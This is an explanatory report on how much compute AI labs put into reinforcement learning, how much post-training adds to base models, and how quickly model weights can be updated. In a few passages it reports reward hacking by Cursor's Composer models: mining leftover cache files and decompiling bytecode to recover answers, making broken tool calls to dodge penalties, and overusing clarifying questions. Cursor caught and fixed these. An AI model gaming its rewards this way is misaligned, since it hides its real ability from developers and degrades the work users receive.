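FLOP can also be performed at different numerical precisions. Nvidia, for example, generated Llama-Nemotron's rollouts in 8-bit numbers and updated the weights in 16-bit ones. Older chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. Nvidia's new Rubin chips do it 4.4 times as fast, according to Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN. 10²⁶ FLOP can therefore take quite different amounts of chip time depending on the precision, which Anthropic didn't specify in its statement.

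Reinforcement learning compute as a percentage of pretraining compute depends as much on the base model as on the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 142,000 GPU-hours for R1's reinforcement learning, or 5% of the GPU-hours used to pretrain its base model. Nvidia used 140,000 GPU-hours on closely related chips for Llama-Nemotron Ultra's, which was less than 0.5% because its base model had taken 12 times as many GPU-hours to pretrain.

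Companies may also classify the same training differently. Cursor counts continued pretraining as part of its own work on Composer 2, so the three quarters that Robinson mentioned include it. A company that had also made the base model might count the same training as pretraining. Without a published split, the share of reinforcement learning alone in Composer 2 could be anything below 75%.

The compute used to produce synthetic data is also hard to assign to one stage of training. The model that generates the data has often been through reinforcement learning, and developers may use the data for pretraining, mid-training or fine-tuning. Counting the 4.9 million GPU-hours of data work for Olmo 3 as post-training would greatly change post-training's share of the model's compute.

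Newer recipes that merge specialist models make reinforcement learning compute even harder to count. In the version that Lambert traces to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, and that DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also use, each specialist goes through its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before the final model learns from all of them by on-policy distillation. If a report gives compute for the last stage only, reinforcement learning will seem to have used very little. Nesov suspects that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 may similarly owe part of its strength to distillation from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the figure for Opus leaves out most of the compute that went into producing it.

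Companies that start from someone else's model publish only their own spending. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so its whole training budget went to training after Moonshot's pretraining. Moonshot's spending would cover the pretraining run and whatever post-training it did for Kimi K2.5. The share that either company spent after pretraining therefore doesn't describe Composer 2's training as a whole.

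Compute shares calculated for a whole company include much more than final training runs. Epoch AI thinks that, including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training took less. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025.

The same number of GPU-hours can supply very different amounts of computation, depending on how efficiently the hardware is used. Anthropic's 2026 spending is an example. Josh You reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, which would buy 5 billion GPU-hours at $2 each. If 55% of those hours went to post-training, as SemiAnalysis estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, post-training used 2.75 billion GPU-hours. At the efficiency of Meta's 2024 pretraining, those hours would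 supply 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 33 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that most Claude models stayed under in all their training. At R1-Zero's efficiency, which is about a twentieth as high, they would supply 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Anthropic doesn't rent H100s at a flat $2, and its own split may differ from the combined one. But the calculation shows that both numbers can be true. Post-training can use most of a company's chips while requiring only a modest amount of computation for each released model, if the chips run inefficiently and spend much of their time on experiments, specialist models and models that are never released.

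Anthropic has published some figures on how it allocates compute, but they don't separate reinforcement learning from other training stages. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that the public could follow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and research driven by AI itself took about 12%. These categories are based on purpose, so a reinforcement learning run could belong to either or neither.

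Outsiders can't estimate reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves either, because, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. In 2026 the two companies became much more open about how good their base models are, but outsiders still have to guess how much compute goes to reinforcement learning, which seems to take most of the companies' chips.

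### Who can still afford it?

Lambert thinks complete post-training at the frontier is quickly moving out of reach of smaller groups, much as pretraining had by early 2023. He has worked on open post-training recipes since 2023, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and now runs Trillium Labs. He thinks the problem can be solved, but only with a lot of money and commitment. People who raise money for open research have a reason to stress how much it needs, but the costs Lambert lists are real.

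Long tasks are the largest of them. Microsoft's AI division published the duration of a million rollouts from one day of a production run, and Lambert's slides include the results:

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
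| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

R1-Zero's run produced about 640,000 rollouts a day, so Microsoft's million isn't many more. But R1-Zero's rollouts averaged perhaps 4,000 tokens, while Lambert thinks the longer kinds of task in Microsoft's run probably take millions. If so, each of those rollouts needs hundreds of times as many tokens as one of DeepSeek's did. Lambert doesn't place Microsoft at the frontier, so the leading labs may use even more.

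When no program can check an answer, a second language model often has to grade it, which takes additional compute. Some companies also run a monitor that reads the model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored.

Labs pay for data as well as chips. According to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, SemiAnalysis expects the leading labs' data budgets to pass $10 billion in 2026 and puts the price of a single high-quality software-engineering task for reinforcement learning above $10,000. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that a shortage of suitable problems could stall the growth of reinforcement learning before a shortage of chips did. These prices suggest that good problems are scarce.

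R1-Zero's training run sampled about 330,000 questions. Cursor never trains Composer 2 on the same task twice. If a developer followed that rule and bought 330,000 tasks at $10,000 each, it would pay $3.3 billion. No developer needs to buy every task at that price, but the potential cost explains why companies try so hard to generate tasks automatically.

In one of Cursor's methods, an AI agent deletes a feature from a real code base with a large set of tests, leaving the rest of the program working. The model being trained must write the feature again, and the original tests provide the reward. This costs little per task, but it leaves traces of the answer in the code base or its surrounding files. In one case Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function from it. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a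 missing interface. Cursor caught these workarounds with monitoring agents, which add to the cost of training at this scale.

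## How much can post-training add to a base model?

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on an index of general ability that Anthropic maintains, although their base models predict text almost equally well. At the field's recent pace, 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress. So post-training, together with the longer reasoning it makes possible, can add a great deal. How much more it can add is less clear. Each extra point takes far more reinforcement learning than the last, and a weak base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

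### Similar base models, very different scores

The comparison became possible in late 2026, when Pachocki and then Kaplan published pretraining losses for their companies' models. Kaplan also gave index scores for a few older models, to show how much the loss leaves out. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
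| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 40.5%, and GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 corresponds to 41.6%.

o1's loss matches GPT-4o's, which fits SemiAnalysis's report that OpenAI built both on the same base model. o3's is about 0.002 lower. That might reflect a little extra pretraining, as some observers suspected, or just rounding. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

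GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much a better base model raised scores at the time. Although it was not a reasoning model, it scored 10 points above GPT-4o. The reasoning models o1 and o3 gained 15.5 and 22 points from bases that were hardly better than GPT-4o's. Some of GPT-4.5's 10 points may have come from post-training, since OpenAI's methods improved in the nine months between the releases of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

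### What does the index measure?

Anthropic adapted its index from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built to compare models that have taken different tests. The method, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, is item response theory, which also underlies many school examinations. It gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, and chooses the values that best explain the observed scores. In a simple version,

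chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the questions right. Because a hard benchmark and an easy one sit on the same scale, the method can score two models that have few tests in common.

The size of a point depends on the statistical model, so the step from 130 to 140 needn't be as large as the step from 140 to 150. Anthropic's version also links different companies' models only weakly. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own, with little overlap between the two sources. The companion page *Epoch AI* warns against comparing Anthropic's scores directly with the public ones.

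The indexes happen to agree fairly well, though, on o1 and o3, the two models that matter most here. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5 for o3. On the public index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. The estimate that a 22-point gain takes a year and a half uses the faster rate.

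A harder problem is that models with similar pretraining loss can still differ in how much they reason before answering. o3 writes thousands of tokens of reasoning first, and GPT-4o doesn't. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord separates the effect of the training itself from the effect of longer reasoning by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic probably derived from it. At the same number of tokens, reinforcement learning made 3.7 somewhat better on a mathematics benchmark. But 3.7 could also make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which improved its score much more. Unlike the training, which the developer pays for once, the longer reasoning adds a cost every time the model answers a difficult question.

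Epoch AI has the same difficulty explaining why progress sped up in 2024, because companies began using more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and explicit reasoning within the same few months. Three of its four capability measures showed an acceleration, but the fourth, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, did not. In those tasks, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hadn't focused on conditions like these. If that is right, the gains from post-training depend heavily on whether the developer trained for similar conditions.

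### What does a better base model contribute?

OpenAI's record up to the end of 2025 is good evidence that post-training can add a lot to a base model. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress over those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

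Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the loss has since fallen below 0.8. The typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4, and to 47% at a loss of 0.76. Pachocki says a model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Anthropic's data show a similar pattern. 机器之心 reports that the company's unreleased November model had a much lower loss than earlier ones and scored clearly higher on the capability index than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

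These results suggest that developers have not found a substitute for a good base model, but they are correlations, and the newer models presumably had more reinforcement learning as well. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes post-training as a way for a model to use the knowledge it gained in pretraining. Reasoning at length doesn't lower the pretraining loss, so at least on this measure, a model can't make up for a weak base by thinking for longer.

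Cotra and Denain found that the fall in OpenAI's loss sped up sevenfold, but this doesn't mean that the models' abilities are improving seven times as fast. Before that acceleration, OpenAI's loss was falling by only 0.022 a year, yet from September 2024 the best models gained points on Epoch AI's index more than twice as fast as models without reasoning.

One reason is that pretraining is only part of what makes a model better, so if its share is small, it has to speed up enormously to speed up overall progress much. Suppose pretraining had been adding 2 of the 14 points a year and post-training the other 12. If pretraining became seven times as productive and nothing else changed, the total would rise to 26 points a year, which is less than double.

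The loss may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI measured it on a small sample of text, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as doubtful but possible. It is also unclear whether OpenAI corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the curve would understate the progress between those two models. That wouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o3.

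METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If models can already solve the hardest tasks in a test, a real acceleration can go unnoticed.

Comparisons between the companies are weaker still. OpenAI's losses are near 0.8 and Anthropic's near 0.23, but each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). According to oaoage, Anthropic adds that a developer can raise or lower the loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the evaluation. Kaplan raised this problem in reply to Pachocki's proposal to limit training by loss, but it also applies when loss is used to judge how much post-training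 added.

### How much does more reinforcement learning buy?

Ord estimates that a developer needs about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from using 100 times as much compute per answer. He bases this on two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. Each plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale, over about a hundredfold range.

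Accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% on the chart for compute per answer, but only from about 33% to 66% on the chart for reinforcement learning, so the second line is about half as steep. A 100-fold increase in compute per answer therefore improves accuracy about as much as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Ord checks this against three later results. Over the 10,000-fold range of OpenAI's launch chart for o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%. The finished o3, trained with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens per answer. By the half-as-steep rule, a tenfold increase in training should be worth a √10-fold increase in tokens, or about threefold. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two benchmarks. That would fit the rule if OpenAI had again used ten times as much reinforcement learning,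 but OpenAI hasn't said how much it used, so this last check partly assumes what it is supposed to test.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still cheap while it was a tiny share of the total training cost. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining, an increase of 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, a 5.5-fold increase. In November 2025, Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point and had perhaps one or two more cheap increases left.

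He also makes a much bolder comparison with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Two earlier studies had estimated that 100 times as much training improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times as much compute per answer. In his comparison, matching each tenfold increase in compute per answer takes a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning, so matching a full step would take a million times as much. This calculation combines two rough estimates, and one of the two studies behind the first estimate was about board games. It supports the view that reinforcement learning alone can't deliver another such step, but the figure of a million could be wrong by a very large factor.

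Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are too limited for strong conclusions. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of the original chart, and the slopes come from a few points. A better method can also change the slope. Epoch AI cites a recipe called Scaled RL, whose line was more than twice as steep as GRPO's on comparable benchmarks, although at far less compute than o1 or o3 used. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's figure from 10,000 to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a minor cost.

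Epoch AI accepts that longer reasoning brings much of the benefit, but doubts that it will stay expensive. To solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive, so the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that such costs fall five- to tenfold each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, distilled models, which do seem more brittle.

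This is a good answer to the claim that users will go on paying heavily for today's abilities. But the first model to do something new may still need a lot of tokens, which would make it expensive to use. The steep fall in pretraining loss during 2026 is stronger evidence against Ord's outlook. He thought pretraining had stalled and that compute per answer was the only kind of scaling left. Within months, base models were improving again, though perhaps more through better algorithms than more compute.

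### Where do the gains level off?

A straight line on these charts can't go on forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Ord presumes that he is looking at the middle of an S-shaped curve. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues at Meta fitted such curves to reinforcement learning runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, write the curve as

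R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^γ)

Here R(C) is performance after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is performance at the start, and A is the ceiling the model would reach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and γ sets how steep the curve is.

For example, a model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 80% and γ equal to 1, would score 25.5% at a tenth of M, 50% at M, 74.5% at ten times M, and 79.4% at a hundred times M. The last tenfold increase requires nine times as much training as everything before it and adds about 5 points.

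A better method can raise the curve's ceiling or reach the same ceiling with less compute. Early in a run the two improvements can look alike, because the ceiling has little effect on the first part of the curve. Shen and colleagues found that they couldn't estimate the ceiling reliably unless a run was long enough to start levelling off. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much more reinforcement learning can add, because for frontier models they have only a few points from the steep part of the curve.

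### How should a developer split its compute?

Khatri and colleagues describe what happens to one starting model. A developer also has to decide how long to pretrain that model before switching to reinforcement learning. Trying every combination of the two with large language models would be far too expensive, so Shen and colleagues studied the question with small models that play chess.

They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights on human games from the website Lichess. The models processed chess moves instead of words, with four tokens per move and a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. Fine-tuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 for any mistake.

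For four of the model sizes, the team started reinforcement learning from checkpoints at different points in pretraining, 36 combinations in all. Within the range it tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about the same number of points:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(weights, pretraining tokens) × log₁₀(C / 10²⁰)

C is the reinforcement learning compute in FLOP. The first term, f, is the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of reinforcement learning, and g is the number of points that each further tenfold increase in C adds.

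Models with lower pretraining loss score higher after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster, while model size had less effect on the rate of improvement.

To see what this means, suppose that one checkpoint has f at 50% and g at 6 points, and a better-trained one has 60% and 8 points. After 10¹⁸ FLOP of reinforcement learning they score 38% and 44%. After 10²⁰ FLOP they score 50% and 60%, so the gap has grown. The weaker one would need about 46 times as much reinforcement learning to catch up with the stronger one's 60%. (These numbers are invented to show how the formula works.)

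Pretraining loss predicted scores better after a lot of reinforcement learning than before any. This gives some support to using loss to forecast what a model will eventually do. The result is compatible with the Sonnet and OpenAI comparisons, where models had similar losses but very different amounts of post-training.

The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the budget. With little compute, the team got the best results by putting nearly all of it into pretraining, because reinforcement learning did little to improve a weakly pretrained model. As the budget grew, further pretraining brought smaller improvements, and additional compute was better used on reinforcement learning. For the model with 20 million weights, the best share rose from 5% to 32%. The team then used the fitted formula to search for the best split at budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP, allowing larger models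 at larger budgets. The predicted best share rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-weight model was the best choice to 28% at the budget where a 680-million-weight model was the best choice.

This finding may not hold for frontier models, so it doesn't establish that most of their compute should go to reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues' largest runs used around 10²⁰ FLOP, a millionth of the 10²⁶ that Anthropic has given as an upper limit for most of its 2026 models. The formula also puts no cap on scores, so at some point it predicts impossible ones. On easy puzzles, where the stronger models were already close to full marks, the relation between pretraining tokens and the rate of improvement no longer held.

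Chess also differs from language in ways that affect the split. A program can check every move exactly, and a chess model doesn't need to know any history or medicine. Doubling the training tokens also cut the part of the loss due to limited data by about 38% in chess, compared with about 18% in a well-known earlier fit for language models. Pretraining on text may therefore stay worthwhile for longer before the shift towards reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues warn against using their numbers as predictions for language models.

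The chess study measured compute in FLOP, but reinforcement learning usually performs far fewer FLOP per GPU-hour than pretraining. A developer who pays by the GPU-hour should therefore give reinforcement learning a smaller share of the FLOP than the chess results suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have moved in the direction those results suggest, but SemiAnalysis's estimates of their split cover whole companies, not single models, so they can't confirm the formula.

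One part of the result does carry over to text, at least on a small scale. The team pretrained a language model with 1 billion weights mainly on mathematical text and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher, and checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster. The test used only one model size and didn't look for the best way to split a budget.

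### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things its base could already do, the base model sets a limit on what post-training can achieve. If it can create new abilities, more of it might go on paying off. Researchers have mostly tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. When each attempt succeeds with probability p,

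pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. So pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem, while pass@k for large k shows whether it can solve the problem at all when given many attempts.

Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave the models several attempts at each mathematics, coding or visual reasoning problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts, but their base models overtook them when allowed many.

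A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%, which makes the model much more useful. With 256 attempts per problem, though, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

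Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that the base model limits what this kind of reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, by contrast, could give a model new patterns of reasoning from a teacher model.

Other researchers disagree. According to Shen and colleagues, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can combine skills from pretraining into new ones, so that a model that can work out f(x) and g(x) separately learns to work out f(g(x)). Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2025) found that their models improved suddenly on some problems after a long period without progress, but failed completely on others.

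The chess experiments are useful because researchers can measure the probability the model assigns to each legal move, instead of only checking its final answer. For the larger models, pass@1 kept rising during reinforcement learning while pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. Longer pretraining often improved pass@16 more than spending the same compute on reinforcement learning. So far, these results support Yue and colleagues.

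But the training did more than exaggerate the model's existing preferences. If it had only done that, the new probabilities would be the old ones raised to some fixed power and rescaled to add up to 100%. With a power of 2, three moves at 60%, 30% and 10% would become 78%, 20% and 2%. Such a rule never changes the order of the moves. Shen and colleagues found that this rule described the average change but fitted only moderately well, and that the best power varied a lot between positions.

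On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it raised some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves, especially where the correct move stayed out of the top three. These gains and losses partly cancel, so pass@16 barely moves even though the model has changed considerably.

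How much of this is "new" depends on the threshold. A move with a probability of 4% falls below the 5% cutoff, but it would still turn up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so calling it a discovery seems generous. A move with a probability of 0.01% would be a better example, but the published categories group the two together. Most chess positions also have only a few dozen legal moves, so a model has few alternatives to the right one, whereas a long proof or a large program can go wrong in vastly more ways.

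The models also got better at considering more alternatives, but they did not learn to look further ahead and still struggled with continuations longer than five moves. In this setting, reinforcement learning improved the choice among moves faster than it improved planning.

On long tasks, reliability and ability become hard to tell apart. Suppose a task has 250 steps, about as many as a typical software-engineering rollout in Microsoft's run, and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish about one attempt in 370,000. If training raises that rate to 99.9%, the model would finish 78% of its attempts. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the difference would be smaller in practice. But in a pass@k test with a few hundred attempts, the model would appear unable to do the task before training and good at it afterward, even though training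 had only made it more reliable at steps it could already do.

This may be why Epoch AI, in its reply to Ord, says that more reinforcement learning lets models complete tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't do before with any amount of compute per answer. Yue and colleagues' benchmarks consisted largely of problems that a model can finish in one answer, where a few hundred attempts give a base model a fair chance of solving them.

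## How quickly can a model's weights be updated, and do the updates accumulate?

Developers can now update a working model's weights in hours, minutes or seconds, depending on how much the model has to learn. The evidence is less encouraging on whether a long series of quick updates adds up to a much better model.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor described a system that keeps retraining its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours.

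Cursor starts each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Its software turns the users' reactions into rewards. The company keeps the details secret, but Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the system looks for signs that a user was happy or unhappy with a response. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Before releasing the new version, Cursor runs tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch anything that has got worse.

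Training probably takes a small part of the five hours. Composer 2 has 32 billion active weights, so training a model of that size on 5 billion tokens takes about 10²¹ FLOP. At the efficiency of Meta's 2024 pretraining, that is 800 GPU-hours, or 24 minutes on 2,000 chips. The rest of the cycle goes to collecting and processing data, testing the new version and releasing it. Cassano says the chips sit idle for long stretches, because Cursor trains each version only on reactions to that version.

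Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one:

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles they took. If users had been keeping 80 of every 100 edits, a relative gain of 2.28% would raise that to about 82.

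A single cycle's contribution is hard to detect. If users keep 80% of edits, a company needs roughly 4,000 edits in each group of an A/B test to distinguish a 1.8-percentage-point increase in that rate from chance. If one cycle adds only 0.1 points, the company needs about 1.3 million edits per group. Cursor has enough traffic for this, but few other companies do.

The training signal is noisy for a similar reason. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training compares the attempts. A real user makes a request once and sees one response, so Cursor needs very large batches. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs the chips that generate Composer's rollouts, adds in the same interview that a failed experiment wastes some chip time in a simulation but gives a real user a bad experience. Cursor therefore can't explore as freely.

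Composer also found two ways to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with broken tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is often appropriate, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, so the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

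Cassano calls the method "pretty inefficient" and says Cursor can't use it to create a model from scratch, because people have to want to use the model before they will give it feedback. Composer first learns to reason and call tools in simulated tasks, and the live updates then improve it.

### Copying new weights to the chips that use them

An update has no effect until the new weights reach the chips that run the model. This matters most in a reinforcement learning run, which transfers new weights to those chips after nearly every step.

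The copying is more complicated than sending a file because training chips and generating chips divide the model differently and may store the same matrix in a different order or format. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) splits the job into working out which weights each chip holds and needs, planning routes so that no chip sends the same data more often than necessary, and deciding when each chip should pause. In one production system at Meta, chips spent up to 27% of the run stalled on these transfers.

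Work other than network transfer often slows weight updates. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a run that sent about 260 gigabytes of weights after every step. The data needed about 0.7 seconds to reach each receiving machine, but the whole update took 15 to 18 seconds because the system also had to gather, convert and load the weights.

Better software removes much of this delay. WeightBridge cut the transfer time for a 30-billion-weight model from 3.57 seconds to 0.18, close to the network's limit. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports updating models with up to a trillion weights in 1.3 seconds, while older frameworks could take tens or hundreds of seconds. Both systems rely on very fast connections within a data centre.

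Cursor had to send weights between continents, which was feasible because it sent only the differences between versions. Dzhulgakov says a transfer usually took under a minute and interrupted the chips generating outputs for perhaps 30 seconds, while a training step took 5 to 15 minutes.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains why those differences are so small. In the five models it trained, which had 0.5 to 7 billion weights, about 99% of the weights looked the same after each step. Nearly every weight had a gradient, and the trainer's 32-bit copy did change. But models usually run on a less precise 16-bit copy, in which a weight changes only if it moves by about 1/256 of its own size.

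A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its 16-bit copy changes. At the learning rate in these experiments, a typical step moves the weight by 0.000003, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the copy.

For a model with 7 billion weights, sending only the visible changes shrank each transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the receiving chips ended up with exactly the same weights. A higher learning rate would change more weights per step, but rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable.

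Delivering new weights can take only seconds, even for very large models, but computing them takes much longer.

### Training on a single problem while solving it

Test-time training updates a model's weights while it works on a task, using its own attempts as training data. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) applied it to problems where a program can score any proposed solution, such as speeding up code or improving a mathematical bound.

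One experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a rank-32 LoRA adapter. At each step, the model made 512 attempts at a problem, most of them starting from earlier solutions that had scored well. The trainer then updated the adapter before the next step. Over 50 steps, the model made 25,600 attempts, at a cost of about $500 per problem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average score. Here only the best solution counts, so the method gives each attempt a weight in proportion to

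e^(β × reward)

where β sets how strongly training favours the top scores. Suppose nine attempts score 1.0 and one scores 1.1. With β at 50, the best attempt gets 148 times the weight of each of the others, or 94% of the total. The method adjusts β during the run, because a value that is too high early on makes training unstable, and one that is too low later makes small improvements count for almost nothing.

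| Problem | Best human result | After test-time training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380876 |
| Code for an A100 chip (lower is better) | 4,531 microseconds | 2,198 microseconds |
| Code for an H100 chip (lower is better) | 1,371 microseconds | 1,161 microseconds |
| Past programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

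The gains range from a tiny improvement in the mathematical bound to code that runs twice as fast. The method made these discoveries with an open model and a few hundred dollars. But it trains the weights only to find one solution. The model doesn't have to stay good at anything else, and the method isn't designed to carry what it learned to the next problem.

Test-time training isn't always quick, either. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) used a related method with an 8-billion-weight model on one workstation chip. A run of 384 attempts took about 32 hours, or about five minutes per attempt.

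*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the cost by leaving the large model frozen and training a small one to guide it. The small model makes the strategic decisions, and the large one writes the solutions.

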